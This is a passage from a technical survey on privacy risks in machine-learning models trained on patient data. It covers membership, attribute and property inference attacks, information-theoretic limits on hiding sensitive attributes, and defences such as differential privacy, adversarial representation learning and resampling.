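Some of the other results depend heavily on the thresholds. Against a CIFAR-10 network with a gap of 7.5 points, RMIA had 100% precision but found only about 2% of the members. The network was 92.4% accurate and needed about 94.5% to count as competitive, though many hospitals would be glad to use a model that close to the best published one.

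A more basic problem is that the review's conditions use averages over a dataset, which can hide highly exposed patients like those Knolle and colleagues found by auditing individual patients. For a patient with an attack AUC of 0.95, the true positive rate is about 22% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the patient was in the data, a positive result would be right about 96% of the time, which meets the review's standard. Correcting for the overlap between training sets would lower this to about 89%.

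The audits used 200 models for each dataset, so they do not settle whether an attack is computationally practical. By the review's criteria, such an attack would require too much computation. But those criteria partly compare the attack's computation with that needed to train the target model, which is a poor guide when the target is easy to train. An attacker could train hundreds of copies of a small classifier for 4,000 patients on an ordinary computer, and then use them against every patient whose record was available. Getting suitable reference data might be harder.

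Ziller and colleagues agree with the review that membership inference has little practical relevance in medical imaging, but they disagree about differential privacy. The review advises most developers to avoid the method because of the loss of accuracy at a small ε. Ziller and colleagues recommend adding at least a tiny amount of noise, because it stopped their reconstruction attack with almost no measured loss of performance. The review also warns that even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences in healthcare, and the five runs on HAM10000 are too few to rule out a drop of that size.

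## Inferring sensitive attributes and properties of the dataset

A model can reveal something sensitive about a person whose record was never in its training data. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, explains this with a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who reads the study and knows that a certain man smokes may conclude that he is more likely to get cancer and raise his premiums. The increase would be the same if he had never taken part in the study.

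In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, describes this goal and Dwork's proof that no informative database can meet it. In Dwork's best-known example, an attacker knows only that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights then reveals her exact height, although she is not in the data. Side information like this exists for any informative release.

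Differential privacy limits only the difference that a person's own record makes, which is a weaker goal than Dalenius's. The limits on attribute inference in the last section have the same scope. They start from the attacker's chance of success without Anna's record, which a model trained on other patients may already have raised.

### Imputation and leakage

Statisticians have long filled gaps in survey data by imputation, which means predicting missing values from known ones. An attacker who wants to know a patient's ethnicity can do the same from general knowledge of the population, without access to the model under attack. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked how much published attacks improve on imputation. On US census data, the attack by Yeom and colleagues guessed people's race correctly 65% of the time, compared with 82% for imputation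 and 78% for always guessing the most common race.

The paper then presents a stronger attack for someone who has the model file. The attack finds the ten network units whose activity best tracks the sensitive value and combines their activity into a score for each person. The main test used a network trained on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. From 10,000 of the training patients, the attacker picked the 100 who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. Random picks would be right 28% of the time. The table shows the share of correct picks, depending on how many other patients' complete records the attacker already had.

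| What the attacker uses | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and the model's confidence scores | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and the network's internal activity | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker who already knew the population well gained almost nothing from the model. An attacker with only 50 records did about twice as well with the model file as without it, because the network had learned how ethnicity relates to the other fields. The confidence scores helped much less. A hospital that answers queries but keeps the model file private would therefore prevent most of this leakage without changing the model's predictions.

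Withdrawing a record often does not protect the patient. Jayaraman and Evans found about 39 Hispanic patients whom the new attack identified but imputation would have missed. After they removed these patients' records and retrained the network, about 23 of the patients were still exposed, and about 11 others had become exposed.

Differential privacy did not help either. At ε = 1, the hospital model's test accuracy fell from 46% to 30%, and the attacks worked about as well as before. On the census data, private training left accuracy at 86%, and the attack became slightly more successful, if anything. The privacy guarantee still held. Against the private hospital model, the attack was right about 49% of the time for training patients and 48% for other patients, so being in the training data made a difference of one percentage point. However, access to the model gave an attacker with 50 records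 a 22-point advantage over imputation.

Researchers disagree about whether those 22 points are a loss of privacy. Some regard statistical inference as ordinary science. Jayaraman and Evans accept this view when the population's statistics are already public, but not when the model makes them available. They point out that the cause makes no difference to the person harmed.

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, take the stricter view that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of people who are not in it, provided they are independent of those who are. In their example, if 98% of construction workers are men, an attacker who guesses that construction workers are male will be right 98% of the time without learning anything private. They therefore compare each attack with the best prediction anyone could make from the original data after removing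 the target's record.

This comparison changes the result of the warfarin study described in the first section. Fredrikson and colleagues compared their attack with guesses based only on how common each genetic marker was, and found an improvement of 22%. Compared with predictions for patients outside the training data, the improvement was only 3%. Francis and Wagner conclude that the study misjudged the model's risk.

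Comparing attacks with a strict baseline can also reveal risks that other methods miss. Francis and Wagner let both the attacker and the baseline abstain on difficult cases, then consider how often each is right and how many people each answers for. As with membership inference, an average can hide an attack that works on only a few people. When they tested an attack on moderately anonymised datasets, more than a quarter of the cases that an older method had classified as safe were at risk. They also cite an analysis of the 2010 US census in which researchers could infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, after excluding everyone in the majority group on their block.

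The choice of baseline matters for a hospital that wants to publish a model. Under Francis and Wagner's comparison, the attack on the Texas network would probably not count as a privacy breach, since a predictor with thousands of real records does better than the attacker with 50. That result would be a good answer for a patient who asks whether it is safe to contribute a record, but it would not reliably show whether publishing the model helps people guess patients' ethnicity.

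### When the secret overlaps with the prediction

If the danger is what the model teaches about the population, the hospital has to remove some of that knowledge. Let Y be the fact it wants to predict, S the fact it wants to hide, and U the output it releases. Perfect privacy requires U to be statistically independent of S, so that seeing U does not change anyone's beliefs about S. The problem is then

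$$\max\ I(U;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(U;S)=0,$$

where I is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another.

Suppose Y is whether a patient will respond to a drug and S is whether the patient carries a genetic marker. Half of all patients carry the marker, and 80% of carriers respond, compared with 20% of other patients. Anyone who sees a perfect prediction of the response can then guess whether the patient carries the marker with 80% accuracy.

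To hide the marker, the system must predict a response for the same share q of carriers and non-carriers. Since 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers respond, its error rate is at least |80% − q| for carriers and |q − 20%| for non-carriers. These two error rates add up to at least 60%, so their average is at least 30%, and no prediction that is independent of the marker can be more than 70% accurate.

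| Patients predicted to respond | Accuracy for carriers | Accuracy for others | Overall accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 carriers, 20 of 100 others | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 65 of 100 carriers, 35 of 100 others | 85% | 85% | 85% | 65% |
| 50 of 100 in each group | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 80 of 100 in each group | 100% | 40% | 70% | 50% |

Every percentage point taken from the attacker costs a point of accuracy. More generally, let g be the difference between the groups' true response rates and a the difference between the rates at which the system predicts a response. For two groups of equal size,

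$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\frac{g-a}{2}.$$

The same result appears in fairness research, because demographic parity, a common fairness rule, also requires equal rates of positive predictions. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the groups' combined error. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) concludes from this bound that at least one group must have an error rate of g/2 or more, which is 30% here.

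If carriers and other patients respond equally often, g is zero and hiding the marker need not reduce accuracy, because even a perfect prediction reveals nothing about the marker. This assumes that the hospital can predict the response well. If its tests work for carriers but not for other patients, its best predictions may differ between the groups even though both respond equally often.

When an attribute is rare, protecting it may barely reduce average accuracy. Suppose only 2% of patients carry the marker, with the same response rates as before. The system can predict everyone else's response perfectly and predict that 20% of carriers will respond. Overall accuracy is then 98.8%, but accuracy is only 40% for carriers, the people whose secret the system protects, and all the errors are in their predictions.

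### When a useful release exists

The 70% solution requires the system to know who carries the marker, or something closely related to it, so that it can predict a response equally often in both groups. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) studies the case where the system sees only the useful data Y. In the drug example, such a system can release nothing useful without leaking information about the marker, because any message it sends more often for patients who respond, it also sends more often for carriers.

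Their condition for a useful release is that some set of numbers v, not all zero, satisfies

$$\sum_y \Pr(S=s\mid Y=y)\,v_y=0\quad\text{for every value }s.$$

It must be possible to shift probability between the values of Y without changing the probability of any value of S. The system can then send messages that correspond to different distributions of Y but the same distribution of S. This is always possible when Y has more possible values than S, but when both have two values, it is possible only if S and Y are independent.

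One of their examples has a secret with two values and useful data with four. The useful data could be, for instance, four diagnoses, and the secret could be a trait that 46.25% of patients have.

| Diagnosis | Share of patients | Share with the trait | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | "A" for 94.2%, "C" for 5.8% |
| B | 25% | 80% | "A" for 90.7%, "D" for 9.3% |
| C | 12.5% | 50% | "C" |
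| D | 12.5% | 40% | "D" |

Exactly 46.25% of the patients who get each of the three messages have the trait, so the message does not help an attacker guess it. A doctor who takes the message as the diagnosis is right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing A. Rassouli and Gündüz proved that no other scheme under these conditions has a lower error rate. But the scheme never reports diagnosis B, so it always misdiagnoses the quarter of patients who have it. B is the diagnosis most closely tied to the trait, and the scheme distributes these patients among the three messages so that the trait is equally common in each group.

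The trade-off can be more severe for continuous measurements. Rassouli and Gündüz proved that if S and Y are jointly normal with any correlation, a system with access only to Y cannot release anything useful. If it also has access to S, it can subtract from Y the part predictable from S and release the rest.

A real classifier usually sees other data X, such as blood counts, rather than Y or S directly. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) study this case in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*. A useful release is possible when some change in the distribution of the blood counts would change the distribution of the diagnosis but not that of the secret. They also limit the total information U may carry about X, as when a device can send only a short message, and give an algorithm for finding good releases under that limit.

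All these schemes depend on knowing the true probabilities. If the trait were present in 60% of patients with diagnosis B instead of 80%, the messages in the table would leak information about it. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probabilities from samples and calculates the worst leakage for every distribution close to the estimate. The method allows some leakage, and its guarantee fails only if the true distribution is not one of these distributions. The chance of this falls exponentially as the number of samples grows.

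### Training a network to hide an attribute

With images or long medical records, nobody can write down the probabilities. Developers instead train a network to turn each record into a representation, a list of numbers that keeps what the task needs and drops the secret. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, analyse the most common method. One network, the encoder f, turns a record X into a representation Z. A second network predicts Y from Z, and a third, playing the attacker, tries to predict S from Z. The encoder learns to help the second and hinder the third. With ideal networks, this amounts to solving

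$$\min_f\; H(Y\mid Z)-\lambda\,H(S\mid Z),$$

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Y or S for someone who has seen Z. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the secret.

The researchers proved a limit on how well any encoder can do both. Let D measure how much the distribution of Y differs between the two groups, from 0 if it is the same to 1 if the groups never share a value. (D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.) Let a be the best attacker's advantage in guessing S. If a is no larger than D, the two groups' error rates satisfy

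$$\text{error}_0+\text{error}_1\;\ge\;\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{D}-\sqrt{a}\right)^2.$$

The theorem covers a task and a secret with two values each, and assumes that the predictor sees only the representation. In the drug example, D is about 0.28, so with a = 0 the errors add up to at least 14% and accuracy can be at most 93%. The true limit is 70%. The theorem correctly implies that hiding the marker must lower accuracy, but it greatly understates the loss.

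A second theorem gives a lower bound on any attacker's error rate, assuming that the attacker's only source of information about S is Z. This bound is also loose. If the encoder hides a balanced secret perfectly, any attacker will be wrong 50% of the time, but the theorem guarantees an error rate of only 19%.

Zhao and colleagues tested nine methods on census records and more than 20,000 photographs of faces. The census task was to predict income while hiding gender, age or education, and the photograph task was to predict gender while hiding age or ethnicity. No method both hid the attribute well and kept full accuracy. Some of the adversarial methods lost a lot of accuracy when λ was large. Gradient reversal, which trains the encoder by reversing the attacker's training signal, was more stable.

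The methods based on differential privacy did considerably worse. Heavy noise removed information about the task along with the sensitive attribute, and light noise removed neither. This is expected, because the noise has to mask whole records rather than just the sensitive attribute. A method that targets the attribute is therefore a better choice for a developer who has one known attribute to hide. But the encoder was trained against one particular attacker, and the defences in earlier sections that were trained this way often failed against a better one.

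### Hiding everything except the answer

Some researchers hoped to create a representation that is useful for one task and reveals nothing else. They borrowed the idea from the principle of least privilege in computer security, which is that a program should have only the access its job requires. For example, a phone would send a service enough information about a photograph to tell whether the person in it is smiling, but not enough to infer their age, race or anything else.

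Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, gave this idea its first formal definition. The service is entitled to learn the answer Y, so it will also learn whatever Y reveals about other attributes. They call this the task's fundamental leakage. In the drug example, it lets an attacker guess the marker with 80% accuracy. Their definition accepts this and limits only what the representation Z adds. For every attribute S, it requires

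$$\frac{\Pr[\text{best guess of }S\text{ from }Z\text{ and }Y\text{ is right}]}{\Pr[\text{best guess of }S\text{ from }Y\text{ is right}]}\;\le\;2^{\gamma}.$$

Even this weaker goal conflicts with accuracy. Stadler and colleagues proved that no representation can satisfy the requirement if it improves predictions of Y by a factor of more than 2^γ over always guessing the most common answer. Suppose half the people in the photographs are smiling and the representation allows 90% accuracy, which is an improvement by a factor of 1.8. Then, for at least one attribute, the representation must improve an attacker's chance of guessing correctly by about that factor or more, compared with knowing only whether the person is smiling.

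The proof assumes that every label is possible for every input. This is reasonable for labels that depend on opinion, such as whether a face is attractive, or labels that contain random mistakes. Because the photograph does not determine the true label, the representation cannot simply copy it. Whatever the representation contains depends on the photograph, and so reveals something about the photograph that the label does not. If the input fully determines the label, the theorem does not apply. The phone can then work out the label itself and send only that, revealing nothing more.

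The theorem also shows only that at least one attribute leaks. That attribute could be any function of the photograph, including one that nobody would recognise or care about. The theorem therefore does not contradict the schemes of Rassouli and Gündüz, which hide a single secret chosen in advance.

In experiments, though, the leaked attributes were ordinary ones. Stadler and colleagues used about 13,000 photographs of faces and trained networks to predict each of 12 attributes. A network trained to detect smiling also helped an attacker infer whether the person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender. For every task, the network improved an attacker's guesses about at least one other attribute by a larger factor than it improved on guessing at the task itself.

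They then used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked most. This worked for that attribute, but in every case an attacker could find another that leaked more than the theorem's threshold. The result supports defences like those of Zhao and colleagues when a single known attribute needs to be hidden, but it counts against any claim that a representation is private in general.

Stadler and colleagues also conclude that least-privilege learning cannot offer an alternative to local differential privacy that loses less usefulness. They proved that local differential privacy implies the least-privilege requirement, and that the same upper limit on usefulness applies to both. But a method that meets only the weaker least-privilege requirement may get closer to that limit. For example, a phone that sends an exact yes-or-no prediction can at most double an attacker's chance of guessing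 any attribute, so it satisfies the requirement with γ = 1, but it does not satisfy local differential privacy for any finite ε.

### Facts about the whole dataset

In property inference, an attacker tries to learn about the training set as a whole rather than any one person in it. Suppose a competitor wants to know whether 40% or 60% of the hospital's 4,000 patients were women. The competitor can train many shadow models on similar data, half on datasets with 40% women and half on datasets with 60%, and then train a classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart from their parameters or predictions. The competitor then applies this classifier to the hospital's model to infer which percentage is correct.

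Ordinary differential privacy does not prevent this, because it protects individual records. If the hospital published the share of women with enough Laplace noise for ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.035 percentage points. The two possibilities are 20 points apart, so anyone could tell which was true.

The definition gives some protection to groups of records, but this protection weakens with every record that changes. Going from 40% women to 60% takes 1,600 changes, because 800 men must be removed and 800 women added. At ε = 1, the probability of a given model could differ between the two datasets by a factor of e^1600, which is no meaningful limit. To reduce the factor to e, the hospital would need ε = 1/1,600. Replacing all 4,000 patients takes 8,000 changes, so at that setting the entire dataset could influence the model no more than a single record can at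 ε = 5, and the model could learn very little about leukaemia.

A defence aimed at the particular property can sacrifice much less accuracy. The hospital could train on 1,600 women and 1,600 men, chosen at random from its patients. The training set would then have the same make-up whether the true share of women was 40% or 60%. If the women and the men are otherwise typical of their groups, no attack on the model could do better than guessing between the two shares. This leaves 800 records unused. For a simple average, a sample of 3,200 has a sampling error about 12% larger than one of 4,000.

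Tests support this approach. Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) report in *Dissecting Distribution Inference* that noise-based defences appeared ineffective against property inference, while simple resampling could be highly effective. *Inf2Guard* (2024), by Noorbakhsh and colleagues, instead uses representation learning, with one objective that removes information about the secret and another that keeps information about the task. It has separate versions for membership inference, property inference and reconstruction. Its theory also includes a trade-off between privacy and utility, so the limits above still apply.

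How much such a defence reduces accuracy depends again on what the model predicts. If sex has little to do with the type of leukaemia, balancing the sexes mainly means losing some data. If the hospital wants to hide how common each type of leukaemia was among its patients, balancing the types also distorts the model's probabilities, because a good estimate for a new patient depends on how common each type is. A clinic that knows how common each type is among its own patients can correct for this, but one that relied on the hospital's model for that information will get worse estimates.

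The hospital also has to decide in advance which property to hide. Balancing the sexes does not hide the share of smokers, and balancing on many properties at once would soon leave too few patients to train on.
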